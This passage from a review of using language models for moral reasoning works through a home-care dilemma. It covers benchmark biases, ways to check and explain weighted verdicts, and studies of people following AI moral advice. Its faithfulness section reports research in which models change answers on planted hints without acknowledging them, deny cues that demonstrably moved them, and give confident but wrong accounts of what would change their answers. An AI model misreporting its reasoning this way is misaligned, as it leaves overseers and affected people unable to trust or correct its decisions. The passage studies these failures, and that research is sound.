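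In a separate set of 150 cases, models have to reason within one named theory. On average, they scored 65.9% for Kantian deontology, 64.8% for Bentham's utilitarianism, 58.0% for Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7% for Gauthier's contractarianism, in which moral rules are bargains between self-interested people. Scores for virtue ethics ranged from 27.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 74.7% for the largest Qwen3 model. If one model argues for every theory in an analysis, its case for deontology may therefore be stronger than its case for virtue ethics just because the model is better at writing the former. The benchmark does not cover care ethics, so even this limited evidence is missing for that theory.

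In the main set, the models did well at avoiding harmful recommendations but on average met fewer than half of the criteria for weighing considerations against each other. (The paper's text gives this average as 41.5%, but the figures in its table average 47.9%.) Scores on mathematics, coding and general reasoning tests did not predict how well a model would do. The Claude models often recommended a "nuanced compromise" without saying what anyone should do. In the patient's case, C looks like the natural compromise, so a model with this habit might choose it under every lens.

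There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. The main results grade the models' intermediate reasoning, and some companies release only summaries of it, which may lower their models' scores. The models also date from 2025, and several newer versions have come out since. Those would need testing on each theory separately, because general ability predicted the results poorly.

Training may help a language model apply a moral theory. *MoralReason* (2025) adds utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based reasoning to 680 ambiguous scenarios, and rewards a model both for reaching the theory's decision and for reasoning in the theory's terms. The paper reports that models trained this way can learn to apply a theory to new situations.

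### A preference for inaction and for "no"

In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several language models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a dilemma set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a follow-up experiment, most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", which people were not, so the models' advice could reverse when the question was phrased the other way round. Both biases appeared again with everyday dilemmas from Reddit. By comparing models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, the researchers traced the biases to that stage of training.

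Both biases would affect the home-care service. A model that leans towards answering "no" would favour keeping the secret if asked "Should the service tell the daughter?" but telling her if asked "Should the service keep this from the daughter?" The bias towards inaction would raise the score of doing nothing, probably under several lenses at once, and neither averaging nor voting can remove a bias that the lenses share.

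Models' answers may also hide how close a decision is. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of choices between transplant patients, models gave an undecided answer far less often than people did, even when a coin toss was one of the options. Yet in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), most of the older models tested were highly uncertain about ambiguous scenarios, judging by how their answers divided between two actions. These findings are compatible because a model can give a firm answer each time it is asked, but not the same answer every time.

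### Checks before relying on the verdicts

Repeating each query is the simplest check. Suppose the deontological score for C varies between 4 and 5 across runs and averages 4.5. With the service's credences, using the average instead of 4 raises C's expected choiceworthiness from 4.9 to about 5.08, which puts it ahead of A at 5.0. If the service ran the query only once, its choice could depend on which score came up. Dubey and colleagues set their model's randomness to zero, which makes results easier to reproduce but hides this variation without showing that the single answer is right.

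Repeating a question can't detect a steady bias, because a model that always leans towards "no" will do so every time. Reversing the wording can reveal this bias, since a consistent model that answers "no" to telling the daughter should answer "yes" to keeping the secret from her. If it answers "no" to both, the service should treat that lens as having given no verdict, because averaging the two answers would produce a middling score that looks like a considered judgement. Neutral rewordings are also useful, since *Discerning What Matters* reports earlier experiments in which simple changes that preserved the moral content reversed models' verdicts.

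If one prompt covers several theories, the analyst should run it again with the theories in a different order, and do the same with the options. A care ethics verdict that changes when the theory is listed first instead of last is weak evidence of what care ethics implies.

The hardest fault to notice is when all four lenses repeat the model's default view in different vocabulary. Asking the model for a recommendation without naming any theory, as Dubey and colleagues did, shows what its default is. A lens that matches the default in nearly every case is suspect. High agreement between lenses is another warning sign, though not a conclusive one, because the theories often agree. In the pooled ratings of Yuan and colleagues, justice and virtue had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and even deontology and utilitarianism had a correlation of 0.55.

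A more decisive check changes one fact that should matter to only some of the theories. For example, lowering the risk of collapse after a nurse's visit from 26% to 8% should change the utilitarian's choice but not the deontologist's objection to telling the daughter. If the patient had agreed that the service could tell his daughter, the deontologist should drop the objection. A model that gives the same utilitarian recommendation at both levels of risk hasn't applied utilitarianism, even if its reasons are fluent. Passing the check is good evidence that the verdict responds to the right facts, but it doesn't show whether the stated reasons produced the verdict.

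## Explaining the combined verdict

Suppose the home-care service maximises expected choiceworthiness, so its system tells the daughter (A). The patient finds out and asks why. He could be asking what made the system choose A, which moral reasons support A, or what would have led it to choose something else. Answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the others.

An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the decision. The decision's justification is the set of moral reasons in its favour, whether or not they had any influence on it. "A scored 5.0 and sending the nurse (C) scored 4.9" is a faithful explanation, but it gives the father no moral reason to accept the choice. "You were in danger and your daughter could act at once" does give him one, and it would be just as good a reason if a software fault had made the system pick whichever option came first on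 the list.

The patient also can't tell from the justification what would have changed the choice. Expected choiceworthiness and the weighted median both pick A, and the moral reasons for A are the same under both rules. The service expected the nurse's visit to leave a 26% risk of collapse. Under expected choiceworthiness, it would have sent her if it had expected a risk below 25.3%, but under the weighted median, the expected risk would have had to be below 20%. If the patient learns only that the service would have sent the nurse at a risk of 15%, he can't work out which rule it used, because that is true under both.

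### Recording the reasons while deciding

A designer can make the justification for a verdict match its cause by building a system that weighs reasons to reach its decision and records how it weighed them. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, sketch such a system for a hospital robot that can either answer a patient's request or recharge its battery. Patients can't tell the robot how urgent a request is, because they might exaggerate, so the robot has information only about how likely each kind of task is.

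They argue that maximising expected utility isn't enough. A robot that did so might leave a patient who needs reviving now, because recharging would let it save more patients later. Even people who think this is the right calculation might not want such a robot, since anyone who saw it turn away would stop trusting it. So they add moral principles, ranked by importance, each of which permits only some options in certain circumstances. If the robot knew all the relevant facts, it could remove the forbidden options and then choose the most useful one left. Since it doesn't, it builds a graph of arguments in three steps:

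1. For every situation that may be the actual one, and every principle that applies in it, construct an argument that certain options are permissible.
2. For each option, add up the strengths of the arguments that permit it. An argument's strength is the probability of the situation multiplied by the importance of the principle.
3. Add the option's expected utility for the robot's ordinary work, and choose the option with the highest total.

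Here is an example with invented numbers. The battery is too low for the robot to answer a request and get back to the charger, and there is a 10% chance that the request is an emergency. The principle of attending to emergencies has an importance of 10, and the principle of not getting stranded for a trivial task has an importance of 1. Answering gets 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 in moral support, and recharging gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the expected utilities are 0.2 for answering and 0.5 for recharging, adding them gives totals of 1.2 and 1.4, so the robot recharges.

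Baum and colleagues give two reasons for settling permissibility and usefulness together in the last step. First, if the robot began by discarding every option with less than the highest moral support, a tiny difference in support could exclude a far more useful option. Second, they think of moral and practical reasons as forces that pull on an agent, and forces add up, so they would prefer an option with 18 points of moral support and 3 of utility to one with 10 of each, although multiplying would favour the latter. The first reason is a good argument against a strict cut-off. The second is only a metaphor, and adding the scores assumes that moral importance and usefulness share a unit, which is at least as doubtful as assuming that two moral theories do.

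The drawback is that nobody can prove the robot will always attempt a rescue when there is some chance of saving a life. In the example, it leaves for the charger despite a 10% chance of an emergency. Baum and colleagues accept this and call the robot's behaviour justifiable, though not verifiably ethical. By construction, the robot always chooses the option with the highest total, and at least one principle permits that option in at least one situation that may be the actual one. The second condition is easy to meet, since a minor principle in a very unlikely situation would satisfy it. For dangerous systems such as autonomous weapons, Baum and colleagues recommend a filter that overrides usefulness completely, even if it sometimes leaves the system with no permitted action.

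The graph contains the information needed for an honest explanation. In the example, moral support slightly favoured answering, and usefulness reversed the result. A patient's family should hear this, and someone with the graph can tell them. But Baum and colleagues leave open how to turn a graph into an explanation people can use. They also warn that if a black box makes the decision and somebody reconstructs the arguments afterwards, those arguments may be rationalisations that played no part in the decision.

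### A model explanation

A weighted sum can also supply its own record. These are the contributions in the patient's case, each of them a score multiplied by a credence:

| Lens | Credence | A: tell the daughter | B: do nothing | C: send the nurse | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.6 | +2.4 |
| Deontological | 0.35 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| Virtue | 0.15 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
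| Care | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.4 | +0.6 |
| Total | 1.00 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.9 | +0.1 |

An explanation for the manager could read:

> The system recommends telling the daughter today (A). It scored each option from 0 to 10 under four moral theories, multiplied each score by the service's credence in the theory, and added the results. A totals 5.0, sending the nurse (C) 4.9 and doing nothing (B) 4.1. The main reason for A is that the patient may collapse and his daughter can act at once (utilitarianism, credence 0.30). She also looks after him every day and can't do it properly without knowing (care ethics, 0.20). The case against A is that he is competent and asked us not to tell her (deontology, 0.35), and that telling her would be disloyal (virtue ethics, 0.15). A ranks last under both of these theories.

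Every sentence in the explanation is true, and it covers the rule, the weights, the reasons on both sides and the margin. The explanation is still misleading, because most readers will not realise how little a margin of 0.1 means here.

### How little would reverse the choice

Moving credence from utilitarianism to virtue ethics hurts A and helps C. Each percentage point moved takes 0.10 from A's total and adds 0.08 to C's, so the lead of 0.1 disappears after about 0.56 points. Other small changes have the same effect:

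| Change | C overtakes A when |
|---|---|
| Credence moves from utilitarianism to virtue ethics | more than 0.56 percentage points move |
| Credence moves from care ethics to virtue ethics | more than 0.77 percentage points move |
| Credence moves from utilitarianism to deontology | more than 0.83 percentage points move |
| The utilitarian score for C rises from 2 | it passes 2.33 |
| The deontological score for C rises from 4 | it passes 4.29 |
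| The care score for C rises from 7 | it passes 7.5 |

Nobody knows their confidence in utilitarianism to within half a percentage point, and the service can't estimate the effect of a nurse's visit that precisely either. So the inputs are too imprecise to support a choice between A and C, but they rule out B, which never came first even when each credence could move by 0.05.

A near-tie doesn't mean that the choice hardly matters. The 0.1 is what remains after 3.0 points in A's favour and 2.9 against, so the theories disagree strongly and happen to cancel out. The explanation therefore needs another paragraph:

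> A and C are too close to separate. We would recommend C if we moved 0.6 percentage points of credence from utilitarianism to virtue ethics, or if we expected a nurse's visit to leave a 25% risk of collapse instead of 26%. The theories differ sharply on both options, so either choice will give somebody a serious complaint.

Without this paragraph, the manager would probably think A was the clear winner and might not notice that anything was missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people who read chains of moral reasoning noticed omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented content. A manager who knows about the tie may reasonably prefer C, because the service can still tell the daughter next week but cannot undo telling her.

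### When a language model writes the reasons

The manager could instead ask a language model for a recommendation and its reasons. Suppose she adds, "I think we should tell his daughter," and this remark changes the model's recommendation from C to A. The model can still write a plausible paragraph from each of the four theories without mentioning her remark.

A model's skill at explaining a verdict is a poor guide to its judgement. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small model to argue 156 dilemmas from classic novels under each of five ethical theories, and rewarded the arguments that the model itself rated best. After training, its answers used "must" and "should" far more often. On ambiguous dilemmas from another source, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But it matched fables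 to their morals slightly less often (53.4%, down from 56.5%), and it went along with a user's questionable framing more often. A model can therefore sound more decisive and be less affected by the order of the options without judging any better.

A model's stated reasons don't always fit its choice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort more than 600 answers that 13 models gave to classic dilemmas, using Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. It placed 86% in the two highest stages, where people appeal to abstract principles, compared with about 20% for human adults. In most of the models, reasons and choices broadly matched, but some gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers assign to lower stages. This is only weak evidence of incoherence, because an abstract principle can support an ordinary choice, such as keeping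 a promise.

The theory behind an answer can also change partway through. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, asked three models to reason in four steps without naming a theory to use. The dominant theory changed between consecutive steps more than half the time. An automatic scorer gave the models about 0.19 out of 1 for justifying these switches. About 17% of the answers never switched and automatically scored 1, so the scorer must have rated almost none of the switches as justified. Human annotators, however, found the switches logical in 94.4% of their judgements. The switching seems well established, but whether it counts as a fault depends on whether the scorer or the annotators judge it.

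### Measuring whether stated reasoning is faithful

None of these comparisons shows what caused an answer. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares the moral grounds that people and models give, says that matching grounds are no evidence that a model's stated reasons produced its output. To test that, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines faithfulness as the match between the concepts that affect a model's answer when changed and the concepts its explanations mention.

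In a common test, the researcher plants a cause by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, then collects the cases in which the model switches to that answer and checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. The rate was 53.9% for hints that invite a model to agree with somebody's opinion, which are similar to the manager's remark. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' intermediate reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, and a manager usually reads only the final answer.

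These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For hints about somebody's opinion, the strictest method gave 53.9% and the most lenient 97.3%. The lenient method mostly counted any mention of the hint, while the strict one required the model to treat the hint as a reason for its answer. The strict standard is right for the home-care service, because a model that writes "the manager favours telling the daughter" and then presents four independent arguments hasn't admitted that the manager's view decided the matter.

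In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested models on moral choices, such as whether to save a group of young people or a group of old people. Short cues, such as a user's stated preference, shifted the models' choice rates by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. Some cues backfired and pushed a model towards the other group. When the researchers asked about a sample of these backfires, in 78% of cases the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected them. DeepSeek was an exception, and admitted the effect in 92% of its backfires on the rescue task. Some of the denials may be true, because a cue that changes the overall rate doesn't change every choice, but they can't all be true.

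A model's claims about what would change its answer are no safer to trust. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps other models predict how it would respond to altered versions of a prompt. Explanations from two Qwen models didn't help. After the two models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The service should therefore test such a claim by changing the fact in question and running the prompt again.

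Other evidence, however, suggests that models can partly report how they weigh features. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of GPT-4o to make choices, such as which flat to buy, by weighing five features with randomly generated weights. The models saw only example choices, never the weights. When the researchers asked how heavily they weighed each feature, their reports had a correlation of about 0.5 with the weights that fitted their choices, and further training raised this to about 0.75. Untrained models' reports showed almost no correlation, so common sense can't explain the result. The patient's case is similar, since the system also decides by a weighted sum. But the choices in the study weren't moral ones, and even a correlation of 0.75 is far too weak when half a percentage point can change the recommendation.

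Settling on a verdict first is also not enough to discredit a model's reasons. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) examines a fact-checking model that can fill in text in any order. The model settled on a verdict early and wrote the justification afterwards. Yet its accuracy was 97.1% when the researchers gave it good justifications and only 57.3% when they gave it corrupted ones, so it was clearly able to use the reasons it was given.

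### What calculations and argument graphs can guarantee

With a weighted sum, anyone who has the scores and credences can repeat the calculation. The contributions add up exactly to the totals, and simple algebra gives the thresholds at which the choice would reverse. An explanation that uses these figures accurately describes how the service combined the verdicts, and nobody has to trust the system's description of itself.

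An argument graph offers a similar guarantee if the system used it to decide. Dargasz makes the stronger claim that the package-delivery agent's actions are morally justifiable because it derives its obligations from explicit reasons. This holds only if the agent has learned good reasons, which Dargasz states as an assumption. If an agent faithfully follows a bad rule, the record doesn't make the action right, but it helps people find and correct the rule, which is an advantage over a fluent essay.

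A filter can guarantee that the system never chooses an option it has identified as forbidden, but the system still has to get the facts right. If it mistakes the daughter for the nurse, a ban on telling the daughter won't stop it from telling her.

None of these guarantees covers the inputs. If a language model supplied the utilitarian score of 2 for C, the service can show that this score added 0.6 to the total, but not why the model gave it. Asking the model for estimates, such as a 26% risk of collapse after a visit, and calculating the score from them helps because the manager can compare the estimates with records of past visits. There are no such records for checking the virtue ethicist's score of 10. The service can at least take the figures in its explanation directly from the stored calculation and use the language model only for the wording, since a model that explains the decision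 from scratch may add reasons that played no part in the decision.

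## Whether giving reasons makes people trust and follow a machine

Designers often add explanations to automated decisions because they expect explanations to make people trust the system more. Trust is an attitude towards an advisor, whereas reliance means acting on its advice, and one can occur without the other. The home-care manager might say in a survey that she distrusts the system and still follow nearly all its recommendations because she is busy.

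Who receives the explanation also matters. Users of a system's output, such as loan officers, recruiters and doctors, can accept or ignore it, while the applicants, job candidates and patients subject to the decision usually have no such choice. Most of the evidence below comes from users.

### Explanations and the trust people report

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the relationship moderate in the abstract and weak in the results section, and "weak" is the better description.

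Even this weak relationship may not be causal. If participants rate both how well they understood a system and how much they trust it, those who already like the system may rate both highly. Two thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys, so the result is mostly about reported trust. Atf and Lewis also concentrated on systems that classify or predict, and paid little attention to language models, which produce explanations in fluent prose.

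*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments, people who read long written explanations in favour of an AI's answer tended to believe the plausible ones without checking whether they were accurate or consistent. It hypothesizes that such explanations help more if the system offers them only when a user's trust is low, since she might otherwise reject good advice. This is a sensible idea, but the system would need a way to measure her trust.

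Trust also seems to affect what people read. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants who trusted the system more used its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence less often (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Both correlations are small, but the same pattern would be a problem for the home-care service, because a manager who trusts the system might read its four paragraphs of moral reasons and skip the records of past nurse visits.

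### Explanations and the accuracy of decisions

A better test of an explanation is whether people decide more accurately with it. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). People who had an AI's prediction and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the prediction alone.

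If scores follow a bell curve, 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would beat a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no benefit. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the prediction.

Even the average benefit of 0.09 may be an overestimate. The benefit was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Results also varied a lot between studies, so explanations may help with some tasks and harm with others.

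The type of explanation made no clear difference. The benefit was 0.11 for showing which facts counted towards a prediction, 0.07 for showing similar past cases, and −0.02 for showing what would have changed the prediction, though the uncertainty around the last figure is wide. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a separate review of explanations that highlight parts of an image, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the outcome, while features of the explanation had surprisingly little effect.

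The meta-analysis is no reason to stop telling the manager what would reverse a recommendation, because it covers classification tasks with known right answers. It doesn't measure whether people notice a near-tie or can defend a decision afterwards.

### Why more trust can do harm

Suppose an explanation makes a manager accept 10 more of every 100 yes-or-no recommendations, whether or not they are right. If 80% of the recommendations are right, eight of those ten decisions change from wrong to right and two change from right to wrong. If only 40% are right, four change to right and six to wrong. The same explanation, with the same effect on her trust, can therefore improve or worsen her decisions depending on how often the advice is right.

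A useful explanation would make the manager more likely to accept good advice and less likely to accept bad advice, so it should sometimes reduce her trust. Atf and Lewis quote Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who argue that being able to understand a system may well lead people to distrust it, and that the purpose is to let them judge whether to trust it. In the patient's case, learning that A beats C by 0.1 ought to make the manager less willing to follow the recommendation.

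Experiments on moral advice can measure whether reasons change people's judgements, but seldom whether the change was an improvement. A lender eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid, but nobody will ever find out whether the service should have told the daughter.

### People subject to a decision

These findings don't carry over to people subject to a decision. A rejected loan applicant has no advice to accept or ignore. An explanation helps her if she can use it to find a mistake in her file, object to the decision or do something differently next time, but studies of users' accuracy don't measure any of this.

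Atf and Lewis describe two more relevant findings. A tool in a Vienna project calculated residents' individual carbon footprints and explained its data sources, calculations and limits. People appreciated the detail but trusted the tool mainly because they believed researchers, not a company, had built it. Other work suggests that people can feel overlooked even when an algorithm decides in their favour, because it seems to ignore who they are and the effort they made. Neither finding is about moral decisions, but together they suggest that the patient may care less about the arithmetic than about who chose it and whether anyone considered him.

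The service also should not aim to restore his trust no matter what. If the system passed on his secret and would do so again, a faithful explanation may lead him to stop confiding in it, and he would be right to stop.

In the EU, some people have a legal right to an explanation whether or not it makes them trust the system. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, someone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman in Austria who had been unable to get a phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, how the system had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The explanation must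 accurately reflect how the system worked, but it need not include moral reasons. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions people make with the help of certain high-risk systems. But the EU is still phasing in its rules for those systems, so for now the data protection rules are the safer basis for a claim.

### The footbridge experiment

Moral advice might be an exception to this. A chatbot has no obvious moral authority, so one would expect people to follow its advice only if its arguments persuade them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). In May 2023, they gave 1,269 people the footbridge dilemma, which asks whether you should push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people.

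Each participant read one piece of advice before answering. It recommended either pushing or not pushing, it either gave reasons or didn't, and it came either from ChatGPT or from a moral advisor, which makes eight conditions. These are the shares who endorsed pushing when the named source was ChatGPT:

| Advice | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Push the stranger | 70% | 77% |
| Don't push the stranger | 27% | 23% |

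The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 percentage points with reasons and 54 without. Giving reasons had no detectable benefit. In both rows, the advice was slightly more effective without them, but this could easily be chance, since with about 160 people in each condition, the margin of error on a difference between two neighbouring figures is roughly 10 points. So the experiment doesn't show that reasons weaken advice, though it makes a large benefit from them unlikely.

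Reasons were no more effective when the advice came from the moral advisor, so the result isn't limited to chatbots. But because every condition included advice, the experiment can't show how far either recommendation moved people from the answer they would have given without advice.

The experiment used advice from ChatGPT transcripts of December 2022, and chatbots have changed a great deal since then. It is evidence of how people respond to a fixed text, not of how persuasive a current model would be. Better arguments might have more effect. The published version has the more cautious title *Justification optional* (2026) and suggests that protecting users "may take" ethical as well as digital literacy, where the preprint had "takes".

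### Three experiments with everyday dilemmas

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used choices that people might plausibly ask a chatbot about, rather than rare dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a bridge. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, and then discover that you could get $300 online. Participants in the UK answered on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the generous one).

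In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice, written by GPT-4o, on each of six dilemmas. Some were told the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. Selfish advice produced answers about 13 points more selfish than generous advice did, and the named source made no significant difference to this effect. Yet participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT, at 58 out of 100 compared with 51.

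The second study let 490 people try the advisor. They answered a dilemma, then asked their own questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the useless version's advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the useful version.

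Everyone then saw the original dilemma again, with sensible advice attributed to AdviceAI. Selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whichever version they had used. Generous advice moved people 6 points after the useful version and 11 after the useless one, a difference that could be chance. The useless version's earlier recommendations of dance had no measurable effect on the advisor's influence.

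This seems to show that people respond to reasons, since a good argument is still good when it comes from a bad advisor. But the advice might also persuade because it looks competent, without the reader following the argument. The third study was designed to separate these possibilities. It had 663 participants, who all used the helpful version of AdviceAI and then received advice to take the selfish option. Only the reasons varied:

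| Reasons given | Example from the laptop dilemma | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The extra $100 could pay for education | About 10 points towards the advice |
| None | A neutral description of the situation | 7 points towards the advice |
| Absurd | Laptops may become sentient and resent a low price | 7 points away from the advice |

The description in the middle row made that advice about as long as the advice in the other two, so length can't explain the results. Landes and colleagues found no significant difference between giving good reasons and giving none, and concluded that people were deferring to the recommendation.

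That conclusion is a little too strong. The 10-point figure, calculated from the averages the paper reports, is 3 points higher than the figure for a recommendation without reasons. A rough 95% range for this difference, calculated from the same results, is −1 to +7 points. So good reasons may have added nothing, or they may have doubled the effect of a recommendation alone. In the footbridge results, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction, which makes a large benefit less likely, but neither experiment could rule out a small one.

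The absurd reasons clearly persuaded less than no reasons. It is less certain that they pushed people in the opposite direction, because the researchers had not predicted that effect. The researchers rightly describe the reasons as "patently absurd", since the same passage mentions alien observers and fortune-telling squirrels. A language model that misjudges the home-care case is more likely to leave out what the patient asked for, or to overstate how well nurse visits work, than to give an absurd reason. The study doesn't test whether people notice omissions or overstatements like these.

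### Deferring and being convinced

The manager might tell the daughter because she defers to the system's recommendation, because its reasons have convinced her that the daughter can act at once, or partly for both reasons. A bystander couldn't tell which, and the patient ends up in the same position regardless.

Landes and colleagues think the difference matters a lot in ethics. We rightly believe physicists about states of matter that we can't check. But many philosophers find it odd to take a friend's or a priest's word that eating meat is wrong. These philosophers argue that someone who defers doesn't develop her own moral understanding, or that her view isn't authentically hers. Others care mainly about reaching the right decision and would welcome deference to an advisor that judged better than we do.

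A more practical objection for a home-care service is that a manager who only defers to the system can't give the patient a reason of her own and won't notice when a case differs from those it handles well. Her review is supposed to catch the system's errors, but it catches very few if she defers.

### Why people follow the advice

*Justification optional* suggests that advice offers an easy escape from a dilemma. If you don't want to choose between killing one person and letting five die, any recommendation brings relief, and its source and reasons matter little. This explanation fits the footbridge results well but the everyday dilemmas less well. In the everyday dilemmas, participants had already answered once before they saw the advice, and on average they leaned clearly towards the generous option, so they had no dilemma left to escape. If the explanation were right, absurd advice should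 also have brought relief, but people rejected it.

The evidence is mostly against the simpler explanation that people defer to an advisor they respect. Participants respected the philosopher more than ChatGPT and the useful AdviceAI more than the useless one, but neither difference affected how far they followed the advice.

Landes and colleagues propose instead that people check whether each piece of advice seems good enough, and follow it unless they see an obvious fault. People often treat computer code this way, running it to see whether it works without fully understanding it. This account fits all three of their studies and the footbridge experiment. But they proposed it after seeing the results, and they don't specify how obvious a fault has to be before people reject the advice.

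Another possible explanation, which neither team's design excludes, is that the dilemmas already contain the reasons. The version without reasons mentioned both laptop prices, so people could see why you might sell for $300 instead of $200. They also know without ChatGPT's help that five deaths are worse than one. A bare recommendation may draw attention to a reason people already had, in which case they are not purely deferring and a written argument adds little. If this is right, reasons should matter more when they contain something new, such as the fact that the nurse has persuaded several patients to restart their medicine.

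An experiment could test this by using a case where the best reason isn't visible in the description. Some people may change their answers merely because they are asked again, so the experiment should also include a group that answers twice without advice. The third study had no such group.

### What people say about their own reasons

People's own accounts of why they changed their minds are inconclusive. In the third study, participants who saw good reasons reported rethinking their answers more than those who saw none, but their answers did not change significantly more. Most participants also disagreed that the recommendation itself was a reason to change.

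Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found something similar in an earlier experiment, published in 2023. According to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80% of participants said the advice had not influenced them. But the answers they said they would have given without it still tended to agree with the advice they had read. The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think* adds that only 67% thought other people would be equally unaffected.

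A survey could easily mislead a company about whether its explanations make managers more likely to follow a recommendation. Managers may truthfully report that the four-theory explanation was thoughtful and made them reconsider, even if they would have followed a one-line recommendation just as often.

### How far the findings reach

These participants read a few sentences of advice once, about hypothetical cases, and did not have to act on their answers. A manager who uses a system every day for a year may come to trust it more, or learn where it goes wrong. Landes and colleagues note that longer conversations may be more persuasive, that the effects they found may not last, and that people in other countries may respond differently. They also suspect that people would defer more in complicated medical cases, which are the cases the home-care service would use its system for.

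Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Regensburg, also found that the source of advice hardly matters. Across four studies, advice from an AI and from a human had about the same influence, in both sacrificial and everyday dilemmas. The advice influenced even people who had already decided, which is further evidence against the relief account. In the first study, advice to follow a moral rule was effective, but utilitarian advice had little effect, even though it came with an explanation. This is hard to reconcile with the 70% who endorsed pushing the stranger, and it suggests that the figures from one dilemma shouldn't be taken as typical.

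### Reports from several theories

In all these experiments, people received advice that favored one side. There appears to be no published experiment on a report that gives the verdicts of several moral theories on the same case, so nobody knows whether such a report makes people more careful.

The nearest test is the third study in Wolff's dissertation, where participants received advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two agreed, people mostly followed the advice. When they disagreed, people chose based on what the advice recommended and how helpful they found it, not who gave it. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people faced with a conflict don't just pick their favourite advisor. But people may call advice helpful because they already agree with it, so the result doesn't show that they weighed the arguments.

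According to The Decoder, the 2023 paper recommended that chatbots either refuse to give moral advice or describe all the possible positions. The paper acknowledged that this is difficult because a chatbot may not recognise an everyday moral problem as one. It did not test whether a balanced answer would have less influence.

Whether reasons make people trust and follow a machine may depend on whether its report ends with a recommendation. If people only check that advice seems good enough, four tidy paragraphs above the recommendation "tell the daughter" may make them more likely to accept it without weighing the reasons. An open report makes no single recommendation, so the manager would have to choose, though she might still take the option that most theories favour or the one at the top of the page.

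A useful experiment would include a mistake that people could catch. Participants acting as the manager could see a report that puts the risk of collapse after a nurse's visit at 26%, along with records of past visits that put it at 8%. Some would get only a recommendation to tell the daughter, some the same recommendation with reasons from one theory or from four, and some an open report. The researchers could then count how many people in each group noticed the discrepancy. This would test participants on a question that has a right answer, unlike the question of whether to tell the daughter.

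## How the moral theory and values behind advice affect trust

The footbridge and laptop experiments varied whether advice came with reasons. Other researchers have varied which moral theory the advice relies on, or whether its values match the reader's. Their results matter for a report that applies several moral theories, because most readers will find one theory more convincing than the others before they start reading.

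### Trust in utilitarian advisors

Myers and Everett (2025) describe four studies with 2,604 people in the UK in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data.

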